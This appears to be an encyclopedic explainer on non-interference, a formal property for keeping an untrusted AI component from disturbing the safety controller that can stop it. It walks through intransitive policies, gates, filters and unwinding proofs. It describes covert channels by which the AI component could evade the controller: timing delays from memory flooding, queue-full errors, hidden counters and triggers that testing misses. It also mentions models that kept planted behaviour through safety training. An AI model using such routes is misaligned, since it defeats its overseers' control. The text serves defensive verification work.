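# Non-interference between an AI component and a safety controller

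## What does non-interference mean for an AI and its safety controller?

Non-interference is a formal property of a computer system that several parties share. It holds between two parties when nothing the first does affects what the second observes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* to state exactly what a secure system must achieve. Its main early use was military secrecy, where a program that works on classified files should have no effect that an uncleared user could notice. The same property can express the requirement that a powerful and unpredictable AI system be unable to disturb the safety controller meant to stop it.

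### The machine and the threat model

A machine that moves things in the physical world, such as a robot or a vehicle, can run an AI component and a safety controller as software on the same computer. The AI component is built with machine learning and proposes actions. The safety controller is far smaller and can stop those actions or override them with its own.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design of this kind. A hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, keeps the neural network and a safety monitor in separate domains. The monitor analyses the state of the system and the behaviour of the network, and when it finds a potentially unsafe state, it commands a switch to a simpler, safer controller. This older pattern, in which a simple controller backs up a complicated one, is called Simplex. The hypervisor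 also bounds the delay of messages between the domains and divides the processor's cache and the memory bandwidth between them to reduce interference.

The hypervisor gets this much attention because the safety controller helps only while it keeps working. The controller's simplicity doesn't help if the AI component can overwrite its memory or delay it until the robot's arm has already swung. Giving each part its own computer would remove many of these ways to interfere. Aircraft used to have roughly that protection, since each function had its own computer and a fault tended to stay where it started. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) explains that newer designs put many functions on one shared computer, which blurs the boundaries between them, and that partitioning is the attempt to restore those boundaries.

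Rushby's slide deck *Partitioning and Protection* draws a useful distinction from aviation. Component X has strict protection from component Y if no behaviour of Y has any effect on the operation of X. It has safe protection if no behaviour of Y affects the safety properties of X. Non-interference is the mathematical form of strict protection. Safe protection may be enough for a given machine, but it requires a correct list of the safety properties. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a NASA report, applied modelling techniques from computer security to partitioning, so methods for protecting secrets were being used for safety well before modern AI.

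The threat model here covers more than accidental faults. It assumes that the AI component may take any action its interface allows, in any order and for any reason. Moon and Varshney (2026) formalise this assumption in *Containment Verification*. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they represent the AI as a procedure with no body, so the checker must allow for every value the procedure could return. They assume nothing about the AI's training, capability or intentions, because evidence about a model's inner dispositions has repeatedly proved unreliable. Some models with planted bad behaviour kept it through safety training, and models' written reasoning has not faithfully reflected how they reach their answers. They compare their approach to a reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

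However, "any action its interface allows" may not cover everything the AI component can do. Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect passes through the interface they modelled, and they leave bugs in the language runtime, the operating system and the hardware to other defences. *Guillotine* (2025) starts from those defences and proposes a hypervisor for AI models that might study the hypervisor and its hardware to subvert them later. If an AI component shares a computer with its safety controller, the interface therefore has to include everything the component's code can do to the machine, down to single instructions and memory accesses, and not just the tool calls its designers had in mind.

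### High, Low and the integrity reading

In security theory, the side whose influence is restricted is called High and the side being protected is called Low, so the AI component is High and the safety controller is Low. For historical reasons, these labels seem reversed, since the controller is the part people trust.

In the original setting, High users handled secrets and Low users had no clearance to see them. The best-known early rules came from Bell and LaPadula. Ryan's *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* summarises their model as "no read up" and "no write down". A user may not read a file above their clearance or write into a file below it, so information can move to higher classifications but not to lower ones.

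Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at MITRE for the US Air Force, inverts the secrecy hierarchy to address sabotage, meaning improper modification. A subsystem has integrity in this sense if one can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. One of Biba's examples is a database of transport routes. Many programs may read it, but very few should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. A secrecy label cannot express this combination of wide read access and restricted write access.

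Biba's strict integrity policy gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. A program may read only data at its own level or above, and modify only data at its own level or below. Biba called this the "complement" or "dual" of the secrecy policy, and he proved that the integrity level cannot rise along any chain of reads and writes. Contaminated data therefore cannot reach a well-trusted program through intermediaries.

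Both readings use the same kind of mathematical ordering, in which influence may only travel upwards. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, uses both orderings, with public below secret and trusted below untrusted. An untrusted AI component has low integrity, so it sits at the top of the second ordering. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels of this kind in a working agent. An email from an unknown sender carries a low-integrity label, and once it is in the model's context, the agent may not take a consequential action such as sending mail to an outside address.

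Ryan points out that non-interference is asymmetrical. It does not restrict how Low (here, the safety controller) affects High (the AI component). The controller may therefore send commands to the AI component, which is convenient. But the AI component may also watch everything the controller does, so a proof of non-interference does not guarantee that the controller's thresholds stay secret from it.

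Ryan also observes that non-interference rules out causal influence, not just the transfer of information. His example is an encrypted message on a public line. Changing the secret text changes the encrypted text, which violates non-interference even though an eavesdropper may learn nothing. This is too strict to be convenient for secrecy, but about right for a safety controller, because an AI can disturb the controller without sending it any information.

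### The definition

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated Goguen and Meseguer's idea in a notation that much later work follows. A system has a set of states, with an initial state s₀, a set of actions and a set of outputs. Two functions describe how it behaves:

- step(s, a) is the next state when action a happens in state s;
- output(s, a) is the result that action a returns in state s.

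If α is a sequence of actions, run(s, α) is the state the system reaches from state s after all of them. Every action a belongs to a domain, dom(a), the part of the system that performs the action and observes its result. A policy lists which domains may influence which others, and u ⇝ v means that u may influence v. Every domain may influence itself. The machine above has two domains, AI and C (the controller), and its policy includes C ⇝ AI but not AI ⇝ C.

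The central device is a function called purge. Given a sequence α and a domain v, purge(α, v) deletes every action whose domain may not influence v and keeps the rest in order. For the controller, purging means striking out everything the AI component did. The system satisfies the policy if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

Rushby reads the equation as an experiment. The machine starts up and runs through some history α, then the controller performs an action and observes the result. The experiment is then repeated with the AI component's actions removed from α. If the two results differ for some history and some controller action, the AI component has interfered. Letting the controller compare all the outputs it observed along the way, not just the last, gives an equivalent definition.

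The words "for every sequence" define the threat model. The equation does not restrict how the AI component picks its actions, so it covers malicious and buggy sequences alike (random choices are a separate matter). The equation also compares two runs, one of which usually never took place, so, as Ryan notes, examining runs one at a time cannot establish whether non-interference holds. For example, a clean log of yesterday's run does not show what the controller would have seen had the AI component taken no actions.

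### Two registers

A simple example is a machine with two registers, m and x, which hold numbers from 0 to 7 and both start at 0. The AI component has eight actions, write(0) to write(7), each of which stores its number in m. The controller has two actions: inc, which adds 1 to x (going from 7 back to 0) and returns nothing, and read, which returns the value of x.

Suppose the history is write(7), inc, write(3). Afterwards m is 3 and x is 1, so read returns 1. Purging for the controller leaves only inc, after which m is 0 and x is 1, so read still returns 1. The same holds for every history, because x depends only on how many times inc has happened, and purging never removes an inc. The AI component's own actions pass the test trivially because the controller is allowed to influence the AI component, which leaves nothing to purge.

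Now introduce a fault, so that read returns m.

| History before read | Purged history | Correct machine: full, purged | Faulty machine: full, purged |
|---|---|---|---|
| write(7) | (empty) | 0, 0 | 7, 0 |
| write(7), inc, write(3) | inc | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| write(0) | (empty) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The faulty machine returns 7 after write(7) and 0 after the purged history, which is enough to refute the property. It passes in the last row, so a test can miss the fault. A fault would be harder to find if read returned x correctly except when m was 5, and then returned 0. Only histories that leave 5 in m can expose this fault, and with real 64-bit registers a tester would have little hope of finding the trigger by chance. An AI component that knew the trigger could use it at will. Researchers therefore rely mainly on proof, usually by checking single steps (the "unwinding" method), and use testing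 as a supplement.

The drawback of the correct machine is that nothing in m ever reaches the controller, so the controller cannot inspect a proposed action. Dongol (2026) makes the general point in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* that a useful AI agent breaks the classical integrity rule by design, because it pays the amount on an invoice that an attacker may have written.

One response is to keep the strict rule for the few values that matter most. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) does this for a robot's destination. A sign in view of the camera that reads "new destination: Room 103" may influence what the language model proposes, but the destination in force changes only when a newly verified signed token arrives, and a check compares every proposal with that destination. The theorem holds in an idealised model where the labels on data always work correctly, and it covers only the protected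 field. A controller that must read the AI component's proposals needs a version of non-interference that allows influence only through a trusted gate.

### How this differs from access control

The more familiar way to keep programs apart is a permissions table that lists which programs may read or write each object. For the toy machine, the table would let the AI component write m and let the controller read and write x. The faulty machine can have the same table. Its controller has no permission to read m, but the read action fetches m anyway.

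Non-interference specifies an effect and leaves open how to achieve it, whereas a table of permissions specifies a mechanism. Rushby lists two weaknesses of definitions that start from the mechanism. They offer no guidance where the mechanism turns out to be inadequate, and a perverse system can satisfy them as written while being plainly insecure. For example, a system could swap the meanings of "read" and "write" and still obey the Bell–LaPadula rules.

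In a less contrived example from Ryan, a Low user asks to create a file, and the system replies "request denied, file of that name already exists", because a High user has a file with that name. Nobody has read or written anything without permission, yet High has affected what Low sees. On the robot, the same thing happens if the AI component creates a file under the name that the safety controller was about to use for its log, and the controller's request fails. Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, this is interference. In their example, if the commands that create, write and delete a file F do not interfere with a user, and F did not exist at the start, then the system will always tell that user that F does not exist, whatever anyone else has done.

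Permissions remain the usual way to build the separation, and Rushby proved when they suffice. First, the result of an action must depend only on locations its domain may observe. Second, any new value the action stores must depend only on those same locations. Third, the action may change only locations its domain may alter. The permission table must also agree with the policy. If u may influence v, then v must be permitted to observe everything u may observe. If u can alter something v can observe, the policy must let u influence v. The faulty machine breaks the first condition. In a real system, these conditions are claims about all the code that carries out the actions, and the work of verification is to prove them.

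### Routes that nobody intended

Security researchers call an unintended route of influence a channel, and they classify channels by what carries the influence and by whether anyone intends to use them.

- A storage channel works through stored values that one side can change and the other can detect, such as a file, a counter or an error code.
- A timing channel works through when something happens or how long it takes.
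- A covert channel is an unintended route that a sender uses on purpose.
- A side channel leaks without the sender's intent.

These headings overlap, so a covert channel may also be a storage channel or a timing channel. Older texts divide the channels differently. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) treats storage channels separately and uses "covert" for routes never meant to carry information, such as a program's effect on system load.

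Lampson's examples still apply. If a system refuses to open a file that another program already has open, two programs can pass bits to each other by opening and closing files, without either one reading their contents. A program can also send a signal by varying how heavily it uses the disk or memory, because a second program can detect the slowdown. That signal is noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect is, provided it is not zero. Fixing bugs does not remove these channels because, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that works properly.

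In most of this literature, a sender and a receiver cooperate. A safety controller faces a simpler danger that requires no cooperation. If the AI component floods the memory system, the controller runs late. Ordinary memory protection does not prevent this, because merely accessing memory changes the hidden state of the hardware and so affects timing, as Sison (2026) notes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. The definition above does not detect the delay either, because it compares what the controller's actions return and contains no clock. A controller that gives the right answer a second too late still satisfies the equation. The information-flow proof for *seL4*, a small operating-system kernel, has the same limit. It covers storage channels but not the fine-grained timing of the hardware.

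## How can a policy allow one channel and forbid the rest?

The basic definition offers only two policies when a safety controller has to read the AI component's proposals, and neither works. If the policy omits AI ⇝ C, the AI component's actions must not affect the controller in any way, so even a proposal that a trusted gate has checked and forwarded counts as interference. If the policy includes AI ⇝ C, purge keeps all of the AI component's actions, and the AI component may influence the controller by any route, including overwriting the controller's memory.

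### The encryption controller

Rushby studied the same difficulty in a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network, and he called the general problem channel control. The device has four parts. Messages arrive in plain text at a part called Red. Red passes the body of each message to Crypto, which encrypts it, and the header to Bypass, which leaves it readable because the network's switches need the address. A part called Black joins the headers to the encrypted bodies and sends them out. The policy has four edges:

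- Red ⇝ Crypto and Crypto ⇝ Black;
- Red ⇝ Bypass and Bypass ⇝ Black.

The policy has no edge from Red to Black. Such a policy is intransitive, meaning that u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w do not together imply u ⇝ w.

This layout reduces how much anyone has to trust. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) explains that Red may contain malicious code and Black is on the low-security side, so the design does not rely on either. Crypto and Bypass are simple enough to verify. The security argument then has to show that these two components do their jobs and that no other route leads from Red to Black. A robot with an AI component, a gate and a safety controller has the same layout, except that the safety controller, at the receiving end, is the component to protect.

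The basic definition cannot express the policy. Without the edge Red ⇝ Black, it requires that Black observe no effect of anything Red does, even though all of Black's data comes from Red. Adding the edge would allow Red to send plain text straight to Black. Rushby found that the only sensible reading of such a policy under the basic definition is that the component in the middle consists of two halves, one that Red can influence and one that can influence Black. The halves never communicate, so the component cannot forward anything from Red to Black.

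An early method for verifying channel control removed the mechanisms that provide the intended channels, then proved that the remaining parts were isolated. Rushby notes that this method turned out to be subtly flawed.

### Haigh and Young's repair

Goguen and Meseguer treated channel control incorrectly in their first paper, as they recognised in their second. Rushby credits Haigh and Young (1986, 1987) with the first satisfactory treatment. Haigh and Young saw that purge deletes too much. An action by the AI component should be deleted from the comparison run only if no later action by the gate could have carried its influence to the controller.

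Two functions make this exact. Write ε for the empty sequence and a·α for action a followed by the sequence α. The function sources(α, u) gives the set of domains whose influence can still reach u while α runs:

- sources(ε, u) = {u};
- sources(a·α, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}, if dom(a) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u);
- sources(a·α, u) = sources(α, u) otherwise.

The function ipurge, short for "intransitive purge", keeps the actions of those domains:

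- ipurge(ε, u) = ε;
- ipurge(a·α, u) = a·ipurge(α, u), if dom(a) is in sources(a·α, u);
- ipurge(a·α, u) = ipurge(α, u) otherwise.

The new definition of security is the old equation with ipurge in place of purge. For every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, ipurge(α, dom(a))), a).

One can compute sources backwards, starting at the end of the run with a set that contains only u. Each earlier action adds its domain to the set if the policy gives that domain an edge to a member already there. Rushby proved that ipurge and purge delete the same actions when the policy is transitive, so the basic definition is a special case of this one. He called it a historical accident that the special case came first and became the standard.

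### A gate for the two-register machine

The machine with registers m and x needs a third domain, the gate G. The AI component still has the actions write(0) to write(7), which store a number in m, such as a requested speed. The gate has one action, pass, which copies m to x if m is at most 3 and otherwise sets x to 0. The controller now has one action, check, which returns "stop" when x is 3 and "go" otherwise. The policy has the edges AI ⇝ G, G ⇝ C and C ⇝ AI, but not AI ⇝ C.

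Suppose the history is write(3), pass, write(7). The gate copies 3 into x, and the later write changes only m, so check returns "stop". Purge deletes both writes because the AI component has no edge to the controller. In the purged run, the gate copies the initial 0 into x, so check returns "go". The outputs differ, so the system violates the basic definition, although the gate worked as intended.

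The calculation for ipurge starts from the last action:

| Action | Domain | Sources of what follows | Edge to one of these? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write(7) | AI | {C} | No | Delete |
| pass | G | {C} | Yes, to C | Keep |
| write(3) | AI | {C, G} | Yes, to G | Keep |

The comparison run is therefore write(3), pass. It leaves 3 in x, so check returns "stop" and the outputs agree. They also agree for every other history, because the value of x depends only on what m held when the gate last acted, and ipurge keeps everything up to that moment.

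Suppose instead that the controller reads m directly, so that check returns "stop" when m is 3. It then returns "go" after the full history, when m is 7, but "stop" after write(3), pass. Because the results differ, the system violates the definition. The single action write(3) would also expose the fault, since ipurge deletes a write that no pass follows.

Intransitive policies also make the permissions table simpler. One of Rushby's rules says that a domain may observe everything observed by the domains allowed to influence it. This rule would defeat the purpose of the gate, because the controller would need access to everything the gate can read, including m, which the AI component can alter. Rushby proved that an intransitive policy can drop this rule and keep his other conditions. The AI component may then alter m, the gate may read m and alter x, and the controller may read x.

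### What ipurge lets through

The repair makes the definition too permissive. Once the gate acts, ipurge keeps every earlier action of the AI component, regardless of what the gate observed or forwarded, so two broken versions of the machine satisfy the definition.

In one machine, pass copies m to x without checking its size. A 7 reaches the controller, but the comparison run contains the same write and the same pass, so it delivers the same 7. In the other machine, the gate checks m correctly, but the machine also keeps a count of writes that is hidden from the gate. Each pass copies this count into a location the controller reads, so the AI component can send the controller any number by repeating a harmless write. The comparison run contains all of those writes, so the outputs agree again.

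Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect of the definition. Roscoe and Goldsmith criticised ipurge in 1999 using examples in which the trusted intermediary released too much. In *Information Flow Control Revisited* (2004), von Oheimb replied that those intermediaries were wrongly implemented, and that these errors, not intransitive policies, caused at least part of the trouble. His reply is fair for the gate that fails to check m, since an edge in the policy was only meant to define who may influence whom. It is weaker for the hidden count, where the gate's logic is correct and the leak bypasses it.

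In *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (2008), van der Meyden identified a subtler problem. Suppose a robot has two AI components, each with its own gate, and both gates report to one controller. (His example has two secret domains, two trusted "downgraders" that release information, and one public domain.) The first AI component performs a₁ and the second performs a₂. Then the gates perform g₁ and g₂. Since both gates act later, ipurge keeps all four actions in their original order. A machine may therefore show the controller whether a₁ or a₂ came first and still satisfy the definition.

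Neither gate has access to this order, because each may receive information only about its own AI component. Without a shared clock, even their combined information would not determine the order. The gates are supposed to be the controller's only sources of information about the AI components, so if the order reaches the controller, it must have come by another route, such as a sequence number that the operating system stamps on every message. Van der Meyden objects that a definition meant to exclude such routes accepts this one. The example needs two gates. A single gate may receive the order of everything its AI component does, so no order would need to be kept from the controller.

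### Limits on what the gate may know

Van der Meyden's alternatives replace the edited run with an explicit upper bound on what each domain may have learned. For the version called TA-security, the bound is a function ta, short for "transmission of information about actions":

- ta(ε, u) = ε;
- ta(α·a, u) = ta(α, u), if dom(a) may not influence u;
- ta(α·a, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a) otherwise.

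Here α·a means the sequence α followed by a. According to the last line, when a domain acts on u, u may learn both that the action happened and whatever the acting domain was permitted to know at that moment. A machine is TA-secure if any two histories with the same value of ta for u look the same to u.

In the robot with two gates, the first gate's bound just before it acts is (ε, ε, a₁) and the second's is (ε, ε, a₂), whichever AI component acted first. The controller's bound is built from these two values and the gates' own actions, so it is the same in either order. A machine that reveals the order to the controller therefore violates the policy.

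The hidden count still passes because TA-security lets a domain transmit any information it is permitted to have. The gate was permitted to have information about every write, even though it could observe only m. Van der Meyden compares this to forwarding an email attachment without inspecting it, which a gate meant for inspection shouldn't be able to do.

His stricter version, TO-security, lets an action transmit only what the acting domain has observed and done. Suppose the gate observes m. One write(3) followed by pass looks the same to the gate as two write(3)s followed by pass, because m goes from 0 to 3 and stays there. TO-security then requires the controller to observe the same thing in both cases, but the count is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so the machine fails. The correct gate still satisfies TO-security, because what it forwards depends only on m, which it can observe.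 TO-security would reject a gate that first observes the value as it forwards it. A slightly weaker variant, ITO-security, allows a gate to inspect and release a value in one step.

The basic definition is the strongest, followed by TO-security, ITO-security, TA-security and the ipurge definition. Each implies the next, but not the reverse, and all five are equivalent when the policy is transitive. Eggert and colleagues showed that, for machines with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide the basic definition, TA-security and the ipurge definition in polynomial time, but no algorithm can decide TO-security or ITO-security for every such machine. TO-security comes closest to what one wants from a gate that inspects its messages, and one can still prove it for a particular machine, as with the gate above.

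TA-security is the natural compromise. Van der Meyden (2015) showed that Rushby's conditions on single steps, the usual means of proof, establish exactly TA-security. Older proofs that used these conditions therefore already established TA-security and ruled out the ordering leak, although that was not their purpose.

### Filters on the edges

None of these definitions rules out the gate that copies a 7. The gate can observe the 7, and the policy allows it to influence the controller, so even TO-security lets it pass the number on. In his account of the encryption device, Rushby had already treated what Crypto and Bypass must do as a separate problem from the policy.

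In *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, Chong and van der Meyden (2014) add labels to a policy's edges to limit what information may pass along them. An edge from u to v may have a filter function f. When u performs action a after history α, v may learn only the value f(α, a). If the value is empty, v learns nothing from that action. An edge without a filter works as in TA-security. A filter may depend only on information that u is permitted to have, so it cannot authorise u to release information u was not permitted to have.

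For the toy machine, the edge from the gate to the controller gets the filter

f(α, pass) = m if m ≤ 3, and 0 otherwise,

where m is the register's value after α. Take the histories write(6), pass and write(7), pass. The filter gives 0 for both, so the controller must see the same thing after each. The gate that copies everything delivers 6 in one case and 7 in the other, which breaks the policy. The filter also exposes the hidden count, because it gives 3 after one write(3) and after two. The policy now states how narrow the channel is: each time the gate acts, the controller receives one of four values. Whether those four values are safe to act on is another matter.

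Filters can depend on history, as in Chong and van der Meyden's example of the Starlight Interactive Link, a device that connects one keyboard and mouse to both a secret network and a less secret one, with a switch between them. The filter lets information about every use of the switch reach the less secret network, but lets through information about other input only after an odd number of switches, when the keyboard is connected to that network. They prove that in any machine complying with this architecture, no information about activity on the secret network, or about what the user types while connected to it, reaches the less secret network. They could not prove this without the filter, because the device may communicate with both networks.

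A robot could use the same technique to close the AI component's channel after an emergency stop, without changing the policy's edges. Another approach lets the edges change as the system runs. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) compares several definitions for such policies, including one in which ipurge uses the policy in force at each state. Some systems satisfy one definition but not another, so a designer who wants changing edges also has to choose a definition.

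Chong and van der Meyden, in general, rely on the trusted component to enforce a filter, so someone still has to verify that the gate computes f correctly. Their method combines local proofs about the trusted components with the structure of the permitted flows to prove a property of the whole system.

### Accidental gates

Under an intransitive policy, any domain on a path from the AI component to the controller works as a gate, even if nobody designed it as one. The clearest example is the operating system's scheduler, which decides what runs next. A domain can detect that it is running, so the scheduler influences every domain. If the AI component could influence the scheduler, the policy would contain the path AI ⇝ scheduler ⇝ C. Every scheduling decision would then act like a pass, so ipurge would keep all the AI component's earlier actions and the definition would forbid almost nothing.

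In the framework that Murray, Matichuk and colleagues present for the seL4 kernel in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, the policy has an edge from the scheduler to every domain and no edge from any other domain back to the scheduler. They must therefore prove that no domain's behaviour affects which domain runs next. A scheduler that ran a Low thread only when no High thread was ready would violate this policy, because a High thread could delay the Low one by staying ready.

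Cutting the edge isn't always possible, because a logging service may need to accept entries from the AI component and also serve the controller. In *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security*, Zhang (2026) gives the example of a trusted service that stands between downloaded code and a protected library. The downloaded code may use the service to append data to a log that an administrator reads. It may also call the service's print function, which passes the data to the library for processing. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem because the downloaded code, which has no right to influence the library, does so through the service's access.

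Zhang uses a stricter property called nontransitive non-interference, which forbids an intermediary from passing influence on. When a program finishes, a component's values may depend only on the starting values of components with a direct edge to it. Zhang wrote a computer-checked proof in Dafny that every program accepted by a certain type system has this property. The proof does not cover what a program might reveal by failing to finish.

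Under this reading, the gate in the toy machine would be forbidden, since its job is to pass influence on. The reading suits the logging service, which should serve both sides without connecting them. The edges AI ⇝ S and S ⇝ C permit forwarding under one definition and prohibit it under the other, so a diagram of permitted channels is ambiguous until its author says which definition applies. With filters, a single policy can permit some forwarding and prohibit the rest. In another of Chong and van der Meyden's examples, a trusted intermediary may tell the public about one group of users but never about another, such as covert employees. The filter limits each release to what the intermediary would have known if the second group had been cut off from the system. If the AI component takes the place of the covert employees, the logging service can serve the controller without passing it anything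 from the AI component.

### Acknowledgements

Each edge in a policy runs in one direction, but ordinary software tends to reply to messages. If the gate replies "accepted" or "rejected" to a proposal, the AI component observes something that depends on the gate, so the policy needs the edge G ⇝ AI. Without that edge, the gate cannot reply to the AI component's proposals.

A reply can also reveal information beyond its text. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examine a message queue between two threads. The policy allows the first thread to send information to the second, but not the reverse. When the queue is full, the system returns an error to the sender. The receiver can therefore signal to the sender by reading messages or leaving them in the queue, which determines whether the sender gets an error. In the secure version,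 the system silently discards a message that does not fit.

They found this flaw and a second one in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for partitioned operating systems. The second flaw involved a counter of attempts to send. The system raised the counter before checking whether the policy allowed the message, then lowered it if the message was forbidden. A forbidden attempt left no trace in the final state, but a receiver on another processor core could read the counter before the system lowered it and learn of the attempt. Earlier work had reported both flaws in the single-core standard. Sun and colleagues proved that a revised mechanism satisfies intransitive non-interference, in a model that omits timing.

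In the robot, the harm a "queue full" error can do depends on the direction of the queue. When the AI component sends proposals, the error reveals how quickly the receiver is reading them. This leaks some information but does not affect the controller, and the toy policy already permits the controller to influence the AI component. When the controller sends orders to the AI component, the same error is dangerous. The AI component can stop reading and let the queue fill, which changes what the controller's send action returns. The AI component then influences the controller with no gate in between, which the ipurge definition forbids.

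The controller's outgoing channel therefore has to drop messages silently or overwrite old ones. The controller then cannot detect whether an order arrived, so it must be able to cut power to the motors itself, without relying on the AI component to carry out the order.

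## How is non-interference proved?

Each definition so far, from the basic one to TO-security, compares what a domain observes after two histories, and covers every history the machine could have. The main proof method, unwinding, reduces such a claim to facts about single steps.

### Why one run is never enough

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explained in general terms why inspecting one run at a time cannot establish non-interference. They call the record of one execution a trace, and a system has a trace property if each of its traces is acceptable on its own. Access control is a trace property, since an auditor can check each operation in one run's log against the permissions table. Non-interference is not a trace property, because whether a trace is acceptable depends on what other traces the system can produce. If the controller reads 7 after the AI component writes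 7, this is interference only if the controller would otherwise have read something else. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of the whole set of traces a hyperproperty.

Non-interference is one of the more manageable hyperproperties because, for a deterministic machine, two finite runs are always enough to expose a violation. The AI component acts in one run and its actions are removed from the other, and the controller does the same things in both but gets different results. Other hyperproperties can need more runs. For example, if a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across separate runs, exposing a violation may take k runs.

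Suppose any violation of a hyperproperty can be shown with k finite runs. Clarkson and Schneider proved that a system satisfies such a hyperproperty exactly when k copies of the system, running side by side, satisfy a certain trace property. The standard, well-understood way to prove such a trace property is to find an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For non-interference, the invariant relates the states of two copies.

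### The unwinding conditions

Goguen and Meseguer introduced the unwinding method in 1984, and Rushby restated it in the notation used here. It starts by deciding, for each domain u, which states look the same to u. Write same(u, s, t) if states s and t do. This must be an equivalence relation: every state looks the same as itself, the order of s and t doesn't matter, and if s looks like t and t looks like r, then s looks like r. The method then requires three conditions, for all states s and t, every action a and every domain u:

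- Output consistency: if same(dom(a), s, t), then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- Local respect: if dom(a) may not influence u, then same(u, s, step(s, a)).
- Step consistency: if same(u, s, t), then same(u, step(s, a), step(t, a)).

Output consistency means that a domain's view includes everything its own actions can reveal to it. Local respect means that the view doesn't change when a domain forbidden to interfere with it acts. Step consistency means that differences outside the view cannot affect it later.

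The unwinding theorem states that a machine with these properties satisfies the basic definition. Its proof runs two copies of the machine, one through the full history α and the other through the purged history, and shows that they never come to look different to u. Precisely, if same(u, s, t), then

same(u, run(s, α), run(t, purge(α, u))).

The proof is by induction on the length of α. If α is empty, neither copy moves and there is nothing to prove. For the inductive step, we assume the claim holds for α and prove it for α with one more action a in front. There are two cases.

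- If dom(a) may influence u, purge keeps a, so both copies perform it. By step consistency, step(s, a) and step(t, a) look the same to u. The assumption covers the rest of the history.
- If dom(a) may not influence u, purge deletes a, so only the copy with the full history moves. By local respect, step(s, a) looks like s to u. Since s looks like t, step(s, a) also looks like t, and the assumption again covers the rest.

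If both copies start in s₀, the full and purged histories lead to states that look the same to u. By output consistency, any action u performs next then produces the same output in both states, which is the equation in the definition.

In the machine with two registers and no gate, the controller's view is x. Output consistency holds for the controller because read returns x, and local respect holds because write changes only m. Step consistency holds because inc computes the new x from the old one and no other action changes x. The machine has 64 states and 10 actions, so one could check all three conditions for the controller with fewer than 7,000 comparisons, whereas there are ten billion histories of length ten alone.

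This makes it easy to find the fault that testing tends to miss, where read returns 0 if m is 5. The states m = 4, x = 3 and m = 5, x = 3 look the same to the controller, but read returns 3 in the first and 0 in the second. Adding m to the controller's view would restore output consistency, but then write would change the view and violate local respect.

Local respect is not enough for safety, even though it prevents the AI component's actions from changing anything the controller can see. Suppose inc copies m into x whenever m is 5. The AI component's write still changes only m, so local respect holds, but the controller's own action later copies that value into x. This violates step consistency, because the states m = 4, x = 3 and m = 5, x = 3 look the same to the controller, yet inc sets x to 4 in the first and 5 in the second.

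For the basic definition, the method is also complete, meaning that every secure machine has views that satisfy the conditions. Rushby's construction treats two reachable states as the same to u if no sequence of future actions could make u's outputs differ. This is little practical help, because checking whether two states are the same in this sense is as hard as the original problem. Eggert and colleagues remark that finding a usable relation takes significant human ingenuity. The conditions can also fail in states the machine never enters, so Murray and colleagues, who adapted the method to operating-system kernels, require them only in reachable states. Someone must then also prove facts about which states are reachable.

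### The change for intransitive policies

A gate breaks step consistency even when it works perfectly, because its job is to bring something from outside the controller's view into it. Rushby's solution for intransitive policies keeps output consistency and local respect and replaces step consistency with a weaker condition:

- Weak step consistency: if same(u, s, t) and same(dom(a), s, t), then same(u, step(s, a), step(t, a)).

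The change in u's view may now depend on what u can see and on what the acting domain can see. *Event-based Compositional Reasoning of Information-Flow Security for Concurrent Systems* (2023) uses nearly the same condition for concurrent systems, but lets the change depend on the acting domain's view only if that domain may influence u.

This one change suffices because the induction can start from a stronger assumption. In the basic proof, the two copies have to look the same only to u. In the new proof, they have to look the same to every domain in sources(α, u), the domains whose influence can still reach u during the remaining history α. If they do, the claim is that

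same(u, run(s, α), run(t, ipurge(α, u))).

Suppose again that an action a comes before α, and that the copies look the same to every domain in sources(a·α, u). If ipurge keeps a, then dom(a) is one of those domains, so the copies look the same to dom(a). Take any domain v in sources(α, u). If dom(a) is allowed to influence v, weak step consistency ensures that the copies still look the same to v after a. If it is not, local respect ensures that a does not change v's view in either copy.

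If ipurge deletes a, the policy does not allow dom(a) to influence any domain in sources(α, u), since otherwise ipurge would have kept the action. By local respect, one copy can then perform a while the other stays in its current state, and the two remain indistinguishable to those domains. Whether ipurge keeps or deletes a, the copies are therefore indistinguishable to every domain in sources(α, u), and the induction continues. Both copies start in s₀, so they are initially indistinguishable to every domain.

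### Checking the gate

In the machine with a gate, pass copies m to x if m is at most 3 and otherwise sets x to 0. The natural views are m for the AI component and for the gate, and x for the controller. Output consistency holds because check is the only action that returns anything, and its result depends only on x. Local respect has to hold for each pair of domains that the policy separates:

| Domain | View | Domain that may not influence it | Why local respect holds |
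|---|---|---|---|
| AI | m | G | pass changes only x |
| G | m | C | check changes nothing |
| C | x | AI | write changes only m |

The states (m = 1, x = 0) and (m = 3, x = 0) look the same to the controller. After `pass`, x is 1 in the first and 3 in the second, so ordinary step consistency fails. Including m in the controller's view doesn't help, because `write` would then change that view and violate local respect.

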